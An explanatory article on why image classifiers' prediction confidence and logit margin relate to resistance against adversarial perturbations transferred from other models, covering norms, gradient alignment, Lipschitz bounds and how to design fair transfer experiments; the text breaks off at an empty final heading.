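# Prediction confidence and resistance to transferred adversarial perturbations

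## Confidence, perturbations and transfer between models

An image classifier is a program, now almost always a neural network, that takes the pixel values of a picture and returns one label from a fixed list. An adversarial perturbation is a small change to those values, computed to alter the label. The two pictures usually look the same to a person. The perturbation often alters the labels that other classifiers give too, including classifiers that were not used to compute it, and researchers call this transfer. A method that changes one photograph's label on most other classifiers may fail to change another's. The classifier's confidence on the original picture is an easily obtained clue to which photographs will keep their labels.

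### From logits to confidence

The last layer of a classifier produces one raw score for each class, called a logit, which can be any positive or negative number or zero. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by raising e (about 2.718) to the power of each logit, then dividing each result by the sum of them all. The outputs lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1. Softmax preserves order, so the class with the largest logit also has the largest probability, and the classifier assigns that class as the label.

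Suppose a classifier knows three classes and produces these logits for a photograph:

| Class | Logit | e to the power of the logit | Softmax probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 4.0 | 54.6 | 84.4% |
| Dog | 2.0 | 7.4 | 11.4% |
| Fox | 1.0 | 2.7 | 4.2% |

The label is "cat". The confidence is the largest softmax probability, here 84.4%. The logit margin is the largest logit minus the second largest, here 2.0. A blurrier photograph with logits of 2.5, 2.0 and 1.0 also gets the label "cat", but with a confidence of 54.7% and a margin of 0.5.

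Confidence and margin usually rise together, but the margin fixes only the ratio between the top two probabilities, while confidence also depends on all the other classes. A margin of 2.0 makes the top probability e^2.0, or about 7.4, times the second, as with 84.4% and 11.4%. With a thousand classes, a top logit of 4, a second of 2 and the remaining 998 at zero, the margin is still 2.0 but the confidence is about 5%.

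Confidence also depends on the scale of the logits. Adding 100 to every logit changes no probability, but doubling every logit in the table raises the confidence from 84.4% to 98.0%. A model whose logits all doubled would still give every picture the same label, so two models with confidences of 98% and 84% may differ only in the scale of their logits.

Both numbers are computed from the model's output and do not measure distance between pictures. *Exploring and Exploiting Decision Boundary Dynamics for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) distinguishes the logit margin from the input distance. The logit margin for a class is its logit minus the largest logit of any other class. It is positive exactly when the model assigns the picture to that class, and the decision boundary consists of the pictures for which it is zero. The input distance is the size, in pixel values, of the smallest perturbation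 that changes the label. Measuring it requires a search, whereas the logit margin can be calculated directly from the logits of any prediction. *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free* (2024) reports that, in some classifiers trained to withstand perturbations, the margin is a good substitute for input distance when identifying pictures close to the boundary. It is much less clear whether this holds for an ordinary classifier when the perturbation was designed for a different model.

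### What a perturbation is, and how large

The simplest recipe for a perturbation is the fast gradient sign method, which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced. During training, a loss function measures how badly the model does on the correct label. The attacker computes the gradient of that loss with respect to each pixel value, which gives the direction in which changing the pixel would make the loss grow. Then the attacker throws away everything but the sign and moves every pixel value by the same small amount ε in that direction:

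perturbed image = source image + ε · sign(gradient of the loss)

The source image is the picture before any change. Later methods take many small steps instead of one, recomputing the gradient each time. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, instead searched for the smallest change that produces a given wrong label.

An attacker with full access to a model can often change even a confident prediction with a single gradient step. *Beyond Vulnerabilities* (Guo, Qian and colleagues, 2025) shows a photograph of a robin that VGG-19, an older convolutional network, labels correctly with 98.23% confidence. The fast gradient sign method, which takes one such step, changes that label while changing each pixel value by at most 4/255.

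"Small" needs a definition, and researchers mostly use one of two. The L2 norm is the Euclidean length of the perturbation: square the change to each pixel value, add up the squares and take the square root. The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single pixel value, however many others change along with it. The two can rank the same pair of perturbations in opposite orders. Take a grey picture of 100 pixels, with values from 0 (black) to 1 (white):

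- Changing a single pixel by 0.5 gives an L2 norm of 0.5 and an L-infinity norm of 0.5.
- Changing all 100 pixels by 0.1 gives an L2 norm of 1.0 and an L-infinity norm of 0.1.

The faint change to the whole picture is twice as large when measured by L2, but five times smaller by L-infinity. The gap widens in photographs because L2 combines the changes across many more pixels. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels holds 150,528 values, and moving each of them by 16/255 (about 0.063) gives an L2 norm of roughly 24. A claim that one perturbation is larger than another therefore means little unless it names the norm. Carlini and Wagner concede that neither norm matches human perception exactly.

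Perturbations meant to transfer between models are far larger than those that only need to work on one known model. Carlini and Wagner could change the label that Inception v3, a network trained on the ImageNet photograph collection, gave an image using perturbations with an average L-infinity norm of 0.004, or about one step on the 255-step scale of pixel values. Transfer experiments usually allow 16 steps, and Ozbulak, Anzaku and colleagues (2021) allowed 38 in *Selection of Source Images Heavily Influences the Effectiveness of Adversarial Attacks*. In *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-Box Attacks*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016) found that perturbations with a typical pixel change below 2 steps succeeded on the model they had attacked but transferred poorly, so they raised the typical change to about 23.

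### Any wrong label, or a chosen one

An untargeted attack succeeds if the model's label changes to any other label, while a targeted attack succeeds only if the model gives the wrong label that the attacker chose beforehand. For example, if the attacker chose "teapot" for a picture of a cat, the attack fails if the model labels the picture "fox".

Untargeted and targeted perturbations both succeed easily on a single known model, but targeted ones transfer to other models much less often. Liu and colleagues took 100 ImageNet photographs that five networks all labelled correctly and computed untargeted perturbations on one of the five, ResNet-152. The other four networks gave the correct label to only 11% to 19% of the perturbed pictures. Targeted perturbations from the methods of the time also changed other networks' labels, but almost never to the label the attacker had chosen. Liu and colleagues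 got the chosen label to transfer in a large share of cases only when they computed each perturbation on several models together. This difference still affects how people run tests ten years later. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) uses targeted transfer at 16/255 to check results from the easier untargeted goal, and describes targeted transfer at 4/255 as an overly strict stress test.

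The choice of how to compute a perturbation is also separate from the choice of how to score it. Ozbulak and colleagues used targeted attacks, each aimed at a randomly chosen wrong class, but scored transfer as untargeted, counting any change in another model's predicted label.

### From a source model to a test model

If the attacker has the model's parameters and can compute its gradients, the attack is white-box. If not, it is black-box. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, divide black-box attacks by what the attacker gets from the model under attack: its scores for each class, its labels only, or nothing. An attacker who gets nothing has to rely on transfer. The steps are these:

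1. Choose a source model, one whose parameters are at hand.
2. Compute a perturbation on the source model, with as much use of its gradients as the method needs.
3. Add the perturbation to the source image and give the result to the test model, whose internals are unknown.

*Defense That Attacks* (2025) states the strict form of the condition, in which the attacker has full access to the source model and makes no queries to the test model while computing the perturbation. Much of the literature calls the source model the "surrogate" and the test model the "victim" or "target". The term "target model" can mislead, because it is unrelated to targeted attacks.

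How often transfer succeeds depends heavily on the method. Wang and colleagues ran dozens of untargeted attacks under one protocol, with ResNet-50 as the source model and an L-infinity limit of 16/255. Plain repeated gradient steps caused errors on 99.6% of pictures for ResNet-50 itself, but only 36.5% for VGG-16, another convolutional network, and 7.5% for ViT, a vision transformer with a quite different design. The strongest method they tested reached 98.8% on VGG-16 and 90.6% on ViT. If an attack changes nearly every label or hardly any, a study has little room to detect a difference between pictures classified with high confidence and the rest. Even a high average success rate doesn't ensure that an attack will work on a given picture, and *Contract And Conquer* (2026) notes that transfer attacks, though successful, come with no guarantee.

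### How researchers found transfer

According to Liu and colleagues, Christian Szegedy and colleagues were the first to examine transfer, in 2013, using MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Perturbations made for one network also caused errors in networks with other designs, and even in networks trained on separate portions of the data. This was odd because, if adversarial perturbations exploited accidents of a single training run, they should not have worked on networks from other runs.

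Goodfellow and colleagues proposed that the networks all resemble the linear classifier learned from the same data, so a perturbation direction that harms one tends to harm the others. Part of their evidence was that when a deep network and a simple linear model both misclassified a perturbed digit, the linear model chose the same wrong class 84.6% of the time. At ImageNet scale, Liu and colleagues found that the gradients of different networks pointed in nearly unrelated directions, which fits badly with the idea that the networks learn similar weights, but that their decision boundaries aligned well.

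In *Transferability in Machine Learning*, Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016) attacked commercial services. They trained a substitute model with 800 queries to each service, computed perturbations on the substitute, and caused error rates of 96.19% on a classifier hosted by Amazon and 88.94% on one hosted by Google. Strictly, this is a hybrid attack, because the substitute was trained on the target model's answers. Recent attacks can work without such training. *One Attack to Fool Them All* (2026) uses perturbations computed on openly released CLIP models, which match pictures with text. The experimenters query the test models, which are frontier multimodal language models, only after computing the perturbations.

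### Two quantities that share the name "confidence"

In a well-known example from Goodfellow and colleagues, a network labels a photograph of a panda "panda" with 57.7% confidence, then labels it "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence after an adversarial perturbation. Both figures are called confidence, but confidence in the correct label before a perturbation and confidence in the wrong label after it have very different implications for transfer.

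The 57.7% is the network's confidence in its label for the source image. When a perturbation is transferred, the relevant source-image confidence is the test model's, because the perturbation has to change the test model's label. The 99.3% is wrong-label confidence, which measures how strongly the source model favours the wrong label once the image is perturbed. In the panda example, both numbers come from one network because the perturbation was not transferred. In a transfer experiment, they come from different models given different images. For example, the test model might label the clean photograph "panda" with 95% confidence, while the source model labels the perturbed one "gibbon" with 99% confidence.

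Confidence in the source image and confidence in the wrong label have opposite relationships with transfer. Ozbulak and colleagues found that higher confidence in the source image correlated with less transfer. In an experiment by Carlini and Wagner, perturbations transferred to a second model more often when the first model misclassified them with higher confidence. Carlini and Wagner call such images "high-confidence adversarial examples", and a reader who thinks the phrase refers to confidence in the source image will get the relationship backwards.

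The source model's own confidence in the source image is easy to overlook, but it is the only one of these figures that someone with only the source model can measure before the attack. It may be a fair guide to the test model's confidence, though the two models may differ in their confidence on the same image.

Perturbing a large set of source images by one method, on one source model and up to one norm, will change some of a test model's labels and leave others unchanged. The share that changes should be smaller among images the test model originally classified with 99% confidence than among those at 60%, as almost anyone would expect. Someone relying on a confident prediction needs to know how much less likely a transferred perturbation is to change it than a less confident one.

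## Why a larger margin takes a larger perturbation to overcome

A perturbation has to reduce the test model's logit margin to zero before the label changes, so a larger margin should take a larger perturbation to overcome. The size needed also depends on how steeply the margin falls and how closely the perturbation follows the direction in which the margin falls fastest. A perturbation computed on a different model is much less closely aligned with that direction.

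### The first-order account

Let m be the test model's logit margin on the source image. The gradient of m gives the rate at which m rises with each pixel value, and its Euclidean length, g, is the fastest rate at which m can change per unit of L2 distance. A perturbation lowers m at the rate cg, where c is the cosine of the angle between the perturbation and the direction of steepest fall, which is directly opposite the gradient. The cosine is 1 when the perturbation points in that direction. A perturbation at right angles to it has a cosine of 0 and leaves m unchanged, and one with a negative cosine raises m.

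For a perturbation of L2 norm e this gives

margin after the perturbation ≈ m − e · g · c

The label changes when the margin falls below zero. If c is positive, that happens when

e > m / (g · c)

The account is first-order because it treats the margin as a linear function of the input. An attacker with full access to the test model can reach c = 1, which makes the threshold m/g, the first-order estimate of the input distance. For a transferred perturbation, the threshold is this estimate divided by c.

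The same reasoning applies under an L-infinity limit, except that steepness is measured by the sum of the gradient's absolute values. The best direct perturbation moves every pixel value by the full limit in whichever direction lowers the margin, so the margin drops by the limit times that sum. A transferred perturbation moves some pixel values in the wrong direction, and each of these makes the drop smaller.

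With only two classes, the confidence p determines the margin m. Under the softmax, p/(1−p) = e^m, where e is the constant 2.718 and not the norm, so m = ln(p/(1−p)). The table shows three images, all with g = 2, and compares perfect aim (a cosine of 1) with a cosine of 0.1.

| Confidence | Margin | Norm needed, c = 1 | Norm needed, c = 0.1 | Margin left by a norm of 5, c = 1 | Margin left by a norm of 5, c = 0.1 |
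|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.41 | 0.20 | 2.0 | −9.59 | −0.59 |
| 0.99 | 4.60 | 2.3 | 23 | −5.40 | 3.60 |
| 0.9999 | 9.21 | 4.6 | 46 | −0.79 | 8.21 |

A perturbation of norm 5 computed on the test model reduces the margin by 10 and changes all three labels. The transferred perturbation reduces it by 1 and changes only the first label. The second image keeps its label, but its confidence falls from 99% to about 97%.

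Confidence matters more under transfer than under direct attack because of where the attack's strength, e·g·c, falls among the images' margins. The third image needs about 23 times the norm that the first needs, however well the perturbation is aimed. Confidence separates the images when e·g·c lies within the spread of their margins. A weak direct attack, of norm 1, would remove 2 from each margin and would also change only the first label. A very badly aimed transferred perturbation, with c = 0.01, would remove 0.1 and change none.

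At the norms used in transfer experiments, direct attacks are usually far stronger than needed to overcome the range of margins across images. In Wang and colleagues' comparison, plain gradient steps made the source model misclassify nearly every image, so there were almost no surviving images to identify by their confidence.

### The same confidence can hide different margins

With more than two classes, confidence no longer fixes the margin, which depends only on the ratio between the two largest softmax probabilities, p₁ and p₂:

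p₂ / p₁ = exp(−m)

Suppose the test model gives two images the same confidence, 0.60. For the first image, the runner-up class has a probability of 0.39, so the margin is ln(0.60/0.39) = 0.43. For the second, the runner-up has a probability of 0.05, so the margin is 2.48. With g = 2 and c = 0.1, the first image's label changes at a perturbation norm of about 2.2 and the second's at about 12.4.

A confidence p above one half sets a minimum margin of ln(p/(1−p)), the two-class value, because the runner-up's probability cannot exceed the remainder. The margin is largest when all the other classes share the remainder equally. With a thousand classes, a confidence of 0.60 is compatible with any margin from 0.41 to 7.31, and a confidence of 0.99 with any from 4.60 to 11.50. These ranges overlap, so an image classified with 60% confidence can have a larger margin than one classified with 99%.

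The margin can be recovered from the ratio of a model's top two probabilities, and one of the measurements of transfer uses that ratio directly. Logits are safer when they are available, because rounding destroys the ratio when the top probability is very close to 1. For example, rounded probabilities of 1.0000 and 0.0000 could mean a margin of 10 or 30.

### From a margin to a guaranteed radius

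The first-order account gives an estimate. A guarantee needs a limit on how steep the model can be anywhere, and the Lipschitz constant supplies one. A network's logits have Lipschitz constant L if moving the image by some distance never moves the whole list of logits by more than L times that distance. The fastest way to close the gap between the top two logits is to lower one and raise the other by equal amounts, and a list of logits that moves by L·e can close a gap of at most √2·L·e in this way. *Lipschitz-Margin Training* (2018) proves the resulting condition, that the label cannot change while m is at least √2·L·e. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, write it as a radius:

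safe radius = m / (√2 · L)

This is the first-order threshold with √2·L in place of g·c. It assumes a perfectly aimed perturbation and the steepest slope the model could have, so it holds for every perturbation, whichever model the attacker computed it on. A margin of 4.60 guarantees a radius of 3.25 if L is 1, but only 0.065 if L is 50. Brau and colleagues also relate the bound to an earlier result by Hein and Andriushchenko, which divides by the largest gradient of the difference between two logits (the largest value of g in the notation used here).

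A network with a smaller margin can resist larger perturbations if its L is small enough. Brau and colleagues plotted the margin around one image from the CIFAR-10 collection of small photographs, for an ordinary ResNet-56 and for a network built to have L = 1. The ResNet-56 had a margin of 10.2, which fell to zero within an L2 distance of about 0.07, an average slope of roughly 146 per unit of distance. The other network had a guaranteed radius of about 0.24, which by the formula takes a margin of only 0.34. Its margin was 30 times smaller, but its guaranteed radius was more than three times the distance at which the ResNet-56 changed its label.

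For most classifiers in use, the bound guarantees little or nothing. Multiplying the constants of the individual layers gives a valid L for a standard convolutional network, but this L is usually far larger than necessary, which makes the radius very small. Standard attention layers, the main component of vision transformers, have no finite Lipschitz constant. Some software underestimates L, which makes the radius too large. This happens when it stops a common iterative method early, because the method approaches a layer's constant from below. Even a correct radius guarantees only that the label stays the same, so if the model confidently misclassifies the source image, it also misclassifies every image within the radius.

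The bound also gives only a minimum distance to the decision boundary. If L is small, an image with a large margin cannot be very close to the boundary, but an image with a small margin may still be far from it. *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free* points out that two images can both satisfy the bound even when the one with the smaller margin is farther from the boundary, and that margins track input distance poorly in some models.

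### How well the gradients of different models align

The transfer half of the worked example depends on the assumed cosine of 0.1. The cosine's role in the theory comes from *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (Demontis, Melis and colleagues, 2018), which analyses a loss that the attacker tries to raise instead of the margin that the attacker tries to lower in the account above. Under an L2 limit, the paper finds that a transferred perturbation raises the test model's loss by the product of the perturbation's norm, the length of the test model's gradient, and the cosine between the two models' gradients. A direct attack gives the largest possible increase, so the cosine is the fraction of a direct attack's effect that remains after transfer.

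Demontis and colleagues tested this on handwritten 8s and 9s, training source models and test models on separate sets of 5,900 digits. The models were support vector machines, logistic and ridge classifiers, random forests, and neural networks with two hidden layers, all small by today's standards. Pairs of models with better-aligned gradients yielded more similar perturbations, and transferred perturbations caused error closer to that of a direct attack. Both correlations were statistically significant. Strongly regularised source models, whose scores vary more smoothly, tended to align better with the others. Because the cosine between gradients was averaged over digits, the result explains why perturbations transfer better between some pairs of models than others, but doesn't show which digits resist them.

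Many later measurements use cross-entropy, the usual training loss, instead of the margin. With two classes, the gradients of the loss and the margin lie along the same line, so the cosines agree, but the loss gradient is only 1−p times as long, where p is the confidence. At a confidence of 0.9999 it is one ten-thousandth as long, which makes the margin look much flatter around a confidently classified image than it is. With more classes, the loss gradient combines the margin gradients for all the rival classes, weighted by their probabilities, so the cosines can differ too.

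Two early experiments changed gradient alignment deliberately, which makes them better evidence than a correlation. *Stochastic Combinatorial Ensembles for Defending Against Adversarial Examples* (2018) trained 16 pairs of small convolutional models (LeNet) on MNIST digits, pushing the gradients of eight pairs to be parallel and those of the other eight to be perpendicular. The median transfer rate was about 92% for the parallel pairs and 17% for the perpendicular ones. *Reducing Adversarial Example Transferability Using Gradient Regularization* (2019) used a different attack and added pairs trained without either pressure. Transfer was about 69% for parallel gradients, 2% for perpendicular ones and between 4% and 5% for the added pairs.

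Liu and colleagues found that the gradients of their five ImageNet networks were nearly unrelated, with average cosines of only 0.01 to 0.04, yet one-step perturbations along those gradients left the other networks correct on only 7% to 25% of images. This need not contradict the first-order account, because the perturbations were very large. A typical change of 23.5 steps per pixel value, over the 150,528 values of a 224-by-224 image, gives an L2 norm of about 36 on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1. With a cosine of 0.02, that still moves the image about 0.7 in the other network's steepest direction. For comparison, the ResNet-56 above lost its whole margin within 0.07, though on much smaller images.

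A cosine of 0.02 is also well above chance, because two random directions in 150,528 dimensions typically have a cosine within about 0.003 of zero, with either sign equally likely. The results for random noise reflect this difference. When Liu and colleagues added noise of almost the same size as the one-step perturbations, the networks stayed correct on 67% to 86% of images.

Later studies mostly support the link between gradient alignment and transfer. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* reduced each gradient to a map of which pixel values matter and in which direction, then compared the maps. Their similarity was near zero between ordinary ImageNet classifiers and consistently positive between adversarially trained ones, which are trained on perturbed images to make them more robust. At a limit of 4/255, perturbations from an adversarially trained Swin-B caused errors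 on 13.6% of images for an adversarially trained ViT-B, about a third of the 42.0% from a direct attack. Among ordinary classifiers, an attack that always succeeded on its ResNet-50 source had an average success rate of 2.8% on the others. *On the Robustness of Distributed Machine Learning against Transfer Attacks* (2024) found that the cosine similarity between source models and the individual members of a distributed system fell as the number of nodes grew, in line with its attack results.

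The choice of similarity measure matters because two networks can process images in similar ways and still have very different steepest directions. *The Relationship Between Network Similarity and Transferability of Adversarial Attacks* (2025) compared the layers of different networks and found that the similarity scores were only weakly and inconsistently related to the success of transferred attacks.

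Some results fit the cosine account badly. *FlyHack* (2026) compared 50 vision models, whose structure follows the wiring of a fly's visual system, with six small convolutional networks. The average cosine was 0.14 among the fly models and −0.08 between convolutional networks of the same size. Yet when each perturbation had the smallest norm that worked on its own source model, it transferred in 15% of cases among the fly models and 29% among the convolutional ones. At a fixed norm, the rates were 61% among the fly models and 50% among the convolutional ones. Part of this is consistent with the formula, because e differed between sources in the first comparison. The 50% is harder to explain, since a negative cosine should on average have raised the other network's margin. However, the convolutional figure comes from only six networks, two of each size.

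Transfer between two models can also be stronger in one direction, which cosine similarity cannot capture because it is the same in both directions. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* found near-zero similarity between ordinary and adversarially trained classifiers. Yet perturbations from the adversarially trained Swin-B, at a limit of 16/255, caused errors on an average of 78.5% of images in four ordinary networks. The steepness of the test model accounts for some of this, because g depends only on the test model. The paper adds that at this limit a perturbation may simply damage the image content.

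A single direction may also work on both models even when the cosine is low. Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, assumed that a smooth generator produces the images from random numbers, and considered two classifiers that rarely disagree. They proved that most images have a single small perturbation that changes both classifiers' labels. For example, if the two disagree on 2% of images and no class is too common, at least 79% of images have a shared perturbation no larger than twice the generator's Lipschitz constant. The theorem shows that this perturbation exists, but not that an attack on one model will find it. Chen and Liu, in *A Theory of Transfer-Based Black-Box Attacks*, offer a competing explanation of why transfer attacks succeed less often than other attacks, based on the curvature of the surface on which natural images lie.

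### Where the linear account breaks

The formula treats g and c as constants, but both change as the image moves. Liu and colleagues plotted the labels that networks gave to variants of a photograph of an anemone fish, shifted along VGG-16's gradient and along a random direction. Moving the image against the direction of attack brought it to a decision boundary much sooner than moving it along the random direction, although the formula implies that the correct label should have become steadily more secure. This happened because the gradient's direction had changed. VGG-16 also had a small hole of wrong labels inside the region it classified correctly, which the other networks lacked. A small perturbation that moves an image into such a hole changes the source model's label but not the other models' labels. Such holes may help explain why Liu and colleagues' smallest perturbations transferred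 poorly, leaving the other networks correct on 84% to 100% of images.

The formula still holds when the margin curves, provided g·c is replaced by its average along the straight line from the source image to the perturbed one, with g and c both measured at each point. The total drop in margin is exactly e times this average. Anyone with access to the test model's logits can therefore compute the average without a gradient, by subtracting the margin after the perturbation from the margin before it and dividing by e. The margin after the perturbation must be the original label's logit minus the largest other logit, so that it is negative if the label changes. The cosine at the source image is only an estimate of this average, and it gets less accurate as the perturbation grows. This may be part of what went wrong in the *FlyHack* comparison.

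A second difficulty is that a class other than the runner-up may overtake first, because classes differ in both their gap and their slope. If the runner-up trails by 2.0 with a slope of 1, bringing it level takes a perfectly aimed perturbation with a norm of 2.0. For a third-placed class that trails by 3.0 with a slope of 4, it takes a norm of only 0.75. *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free* gives the exact distance to each rival class in a network's last layer as the gap in logits divided by the length of the difference between the two classes' weight vectors. The logit margin is guaranteed to identify the nearest boundary in that layer only if those lengths are all equal.

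When a perturbation is transferred, the source and target networks often have different rival classes. Liu and colleagues computed one-step perturbations on VGG-16 and looked at the images that both VGG-16 and another network then misclassified. The two networks gave the same wrong label for only 15% to 21% of these images. The perturbation had often pushed the second network towards a class that was not a close rival on VGG-16.

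Differences in g and c between images bear most directly on whether confidence predicts survival. An image with a margin m of 4.60, a slope g of 4 and a cosine c of 0.2 loses its label at a perturbation norm of 5.75. Another with a margin of 1.0, a slope of 1 and a cosine of 0.1 keeps its label until the norm reaches 10. Ranking images by margin gives the right order of resistance only to the extent that g·c varies less than m, or at least does not rise with it. If images with wider margins also have proportionally steeper slopes, the advantage disappears, as happens when all of a model's logits are multiplied by a constant.

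Taking logarithms shows how much these differences can weaken the relation. For images where c is positive, the logarithm of the threshold norm is ln m − ln(g·c). If the two terms are uncorrelated and have the same standard deviation across images, the correlation between the log margin and the log threshold is 0.71. If ln(g·c) has three times the standard deviation of ln m, the correlation drops to 0.32. A test that records only whether each label changed at one fixed norm will usually find an even weaker correlation, because it doesn't record how close each image came to the threshold.

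## How to set up a fair test

Slopes and gradient alignment differ from image to image, so it is impossible to predict from theory alone how well confidence separates the images that keep their labels from those that don't. An experiment can measure this by perturbing a set of images on a source model, giving them to a test model, and comparing the label changes with the confidence recorded beforehand. Each choice in the experiment can create a relation between confidence and resistance, hide one, or change its apparent strength.

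### Choosing the images

If the test model mislabels an image before it is perturbed, a wrong label afterwards doesn't show that the attack worked, so most experimenters keep only images that every model in the study labels correctly. In *Towards Evaluating Transfer-based Attacks Systematically, Practically, and Fairly*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2023) drew 5,000 such images from ImageNet's validation set. They note that calculating a reasonable success rate often requires this filter, but they report accuracy on the perturbed images instead of success rate so that others can add a test model later without choosing new images.

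The filter removes hard images, many of which have low confidence. Ozbulak and colleagues kept only the 19,025 images, 38% of the validation set, that all seven of their models classified correctly, and they call the result a "best-case analysis". Most of the removed images are ones that the least accurate models misclassify, and these seven included AlexNet and SqueezeNet, which are old and fairly inaccurate. Removing hard images narrows the range of confidence, which weakens any correlation with it. If the relation is a straight line with even scatter, halving the standard deviation of confidence reduces a correlation of 0.50 to about 0.28.

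*Measuring the Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (2019) was much more selective, using 496 images that all five of its classifiers labelled correctly with at least 0.98 confidence. This threshold was meant to stop random changes from causing errors, which suits a comparison of attacks. It leaves almost no range of confidence to study, although the logit margin could still vary a good deal among those images.

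A histogram of confidence before and after filtering shows how many images were removed from each confidence band. If the lowest bands are nearly empty, the experimenter can require correct labels only from the source model and test model under study. Alternatively, the experimenter can keep every image and count any change from the test model's original label, whether or not that label was correct. It's worth running the analysis both ways.

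### Choosing the models

The source model must not appear among the test models, because a perturbation tested on its own source is a direct attack. Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2026), in *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, ran nine attacks on a collection of 181 models and removed the 18 source models from the test set. An attack success rate close to 100% on one test model, when its neighbours are at 40%, suggests that a source model was left in the test set.

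Test models also need to differ in design. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Transferability*, Yu, Gu and colleagues (2023) computed perturbations on ResNet-50 by repeated gradient steps, with an L-infinity limit of 16/255. These succeeded on 49.0% of images for DenseNet-121, a convolutional network with similar shortcut connections, but on 12.2% for Inception v3 and 1.0% for the vision transformer ViT-L/16. The ranking of attacks can also change with the test model. One method succeeded more often than another on VGG-16 (91.5% versus 85.4%) but less often on ViT-B/16 (9.5% versus 13.4%).

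Adversarial training matters as much as architecture. Fenaux and colleagues found that perturbations worked better when the source and test models were both defended or both undefended. Studies that use only undefended source models can understate the loss of accuracy by a factor of up to 3.73.

Cox and Bunzel (2025), in *Quantifying the Risk of Transferred Black Box Attacks*, propose choosing some source models that resemble the test model and some that don't. They measure resemblance by centered kernel alignment, a score from 0 to 1 for how similarly two networks respond to the same inputs, and suggest cut-offs of about 0.55 and 0.35 for convolutional networks. They don't test the proposal experimentally, but they cite earlier work in which such scores helped to estimate how often attacks succeed. *The Relationship Between Network Similarity and Transferability of Adversarial Attacks* found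 only a weak and inconsistent link between the scores and transfer, although a regression model using the scores could predict success under certain conditions. The scores may help in choosing a varied set of models, but they can't replace measuring transfer.

Each test model should also keep its usual preprocessing. For a ResNet-50, this typically means resizing a picture to 256 by 256 pixels and keeping the central 224 by 224. When Li and colleagues restored such steps, average accuracy on one set of perturbed images rose from 86.16% to 87.79%, so leaving them out makes models look slightly more vulnerable than they are. Confidence has to be measured with the same preprocessing, so that it applies to the same picture the model classifies.

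### Whose confidence to record

Checking the first-order account requires the test model's confidence in the source image, and finding out what an outsider could have predicted requires the source model's confidence in that image. Both are easy to record, preferably as full logits and before computing any perturbation.

Resistance will usually be less strongly related to the source model's confidence than to the test model's, because the source model's confidence is only a proxy for the test model's. A reader who sees only the result for the source model may take a weak relation as evidence against the mechanism, when the two models merely disagree about which images are easy. Comparing the two models' confidences on the unperturbed images shows whether they disagree.

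Recording the test model's confidence on the perturbed image is a worse mistake. The perturbation has already lowered that confidence, and an image that barely kept its label will have low confidence for that reason alone. Measuring it this way almost guarantees a strong relation between confidence and resistance.

### The size of the perturbation, and a noise control

There is no agreed perturbation budget. The usual L-infinity limit is 16/255, but Li and colleagues allow 8/255, or an L2 norm of 5, and Fenaux and colleagues allow 4/255 on ImageNet. For a study of confidence, the budget is better chosen with a short pilot than by convention, because it has to change a substantial share of labels and leave a substantial share unchanged. At the 1.0% success rate on ViT-L/16, an attack would succeed on about 50 of 5,000 images, or an average of ten in each of five confidence bands, which is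 too few to show a trend.

Two attacks under the same L-infinity limit can differ in L2 norm, and one may transfer better because it changes the image more. The experimenter should therefore report both norms, measured on the saved file. Wang and colleagues object that several studies test floating-point images, which an attacker limited to ordinary image files could not send. Saving an ordinary image file rounds pixel values to whole steps, which matters most when the perturbation budget is small. PNG keeps the rounded values exactly, but JPEG compression changes them again.

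A label may change because the perturbation exploits something the two models share, or because the image was so close to a boundary that almost any change of that size would have moved it across. Testing random noise of equal norm helps distinguish these causes. Randomly flipping the sign of each value in the perturbation is an easy way to make this noise. It randomizes the perturbation's direction but preserves its norms, except where pixels are clipped at pure black or white. If the test model shrinks the image first, averaging neighbouring pixels weakens the noise more than it weakens a smooth perturbation, so their norms also need to be compared after shrinking.

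The noise should get as many attempts as the attack. Ozbulak and colleagues found that noise and contrast changes within the attacks' L-infinity limit altered the label of 9,615 images, about half of their set, on at least one of seven models. This count overstates the effect of a single draw of noise on a single model, because they redrew the noise several times when it failed and counted a change on any of the models. Their Gaussian noise, with a standard deviation of 10 pixel steps, also has an L2 norm of about 15, about twice the average of 7.5 for the gradient perturbations that transferred from the transformer ViT-L to AlexNet.

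### Counting the outcomes

Papers define an attack's success rate differently. Wang and colleagues use the share of all perturbed images that the test model mislabels, so images it already misclassified before perturbation can count as successes. One adversarially trained model may already have been misclassifying many of the images, which could explain why three attacks of different strength gave similar error rates on it (39.7%, 40.0% and 40.6%).

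Yu and colleagues measure transfer as Q/P, where P is the number of perturbations that succeed on the source model and Q is the number of those that also succeed on the test model. They selected images that all the source models labelled correctly, but did not require this of the other test models. They report high transfer to spiking networks, whose units send discrete pulses, and attribute it to the weakness of those networks. If the spiking networks mislabelled some of the images before they were perturbed, those errors could explain part of the high rate.

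The conditional and unconditional rates are the same when an attack always succeeds on the source model, as plain gradient steps did for Yu and colleagues on ResNet-50. The rates can differ when the attack is weak. In Wang and colleagues' benchmark, the fast gradient sign method caused errors on 49.2% of images for ResNet-50, the source model, and 54.6% for VGG-16. These totals are compatible with any conditional rate from 8% to 100%, because they don't show how many images caused errors in both models.

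Conditioning can also flatten the relation with confidence. Suppose a weak attack gives these results, with the test model's confidence dividing the images into two groups:

| | 1,000 low-confidence images | 1,000 high-confidence images |
|---|---|---|
| Label changed on the source model | 900 | 400 |
| Label changed on the test model | 450 | 120 |
| Label changed on both | 440 | 110 |
| Unconditional rate | 45% | 12% |
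| Conditional rate | 49% | 28% |

The gap shrinks from nearly fourfold to less than twofold because the conditional rate excludes images that resist on both models, most of which had high-confidence predictions. The unconditional rate measures how often an image keeps its label under attack, while the conditional rate measures how often a weakness found in one model exists in the other. Reports of the conditional rate should also give the attack's success rate on the source model for each confidence band.

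### Reporting by confidence band

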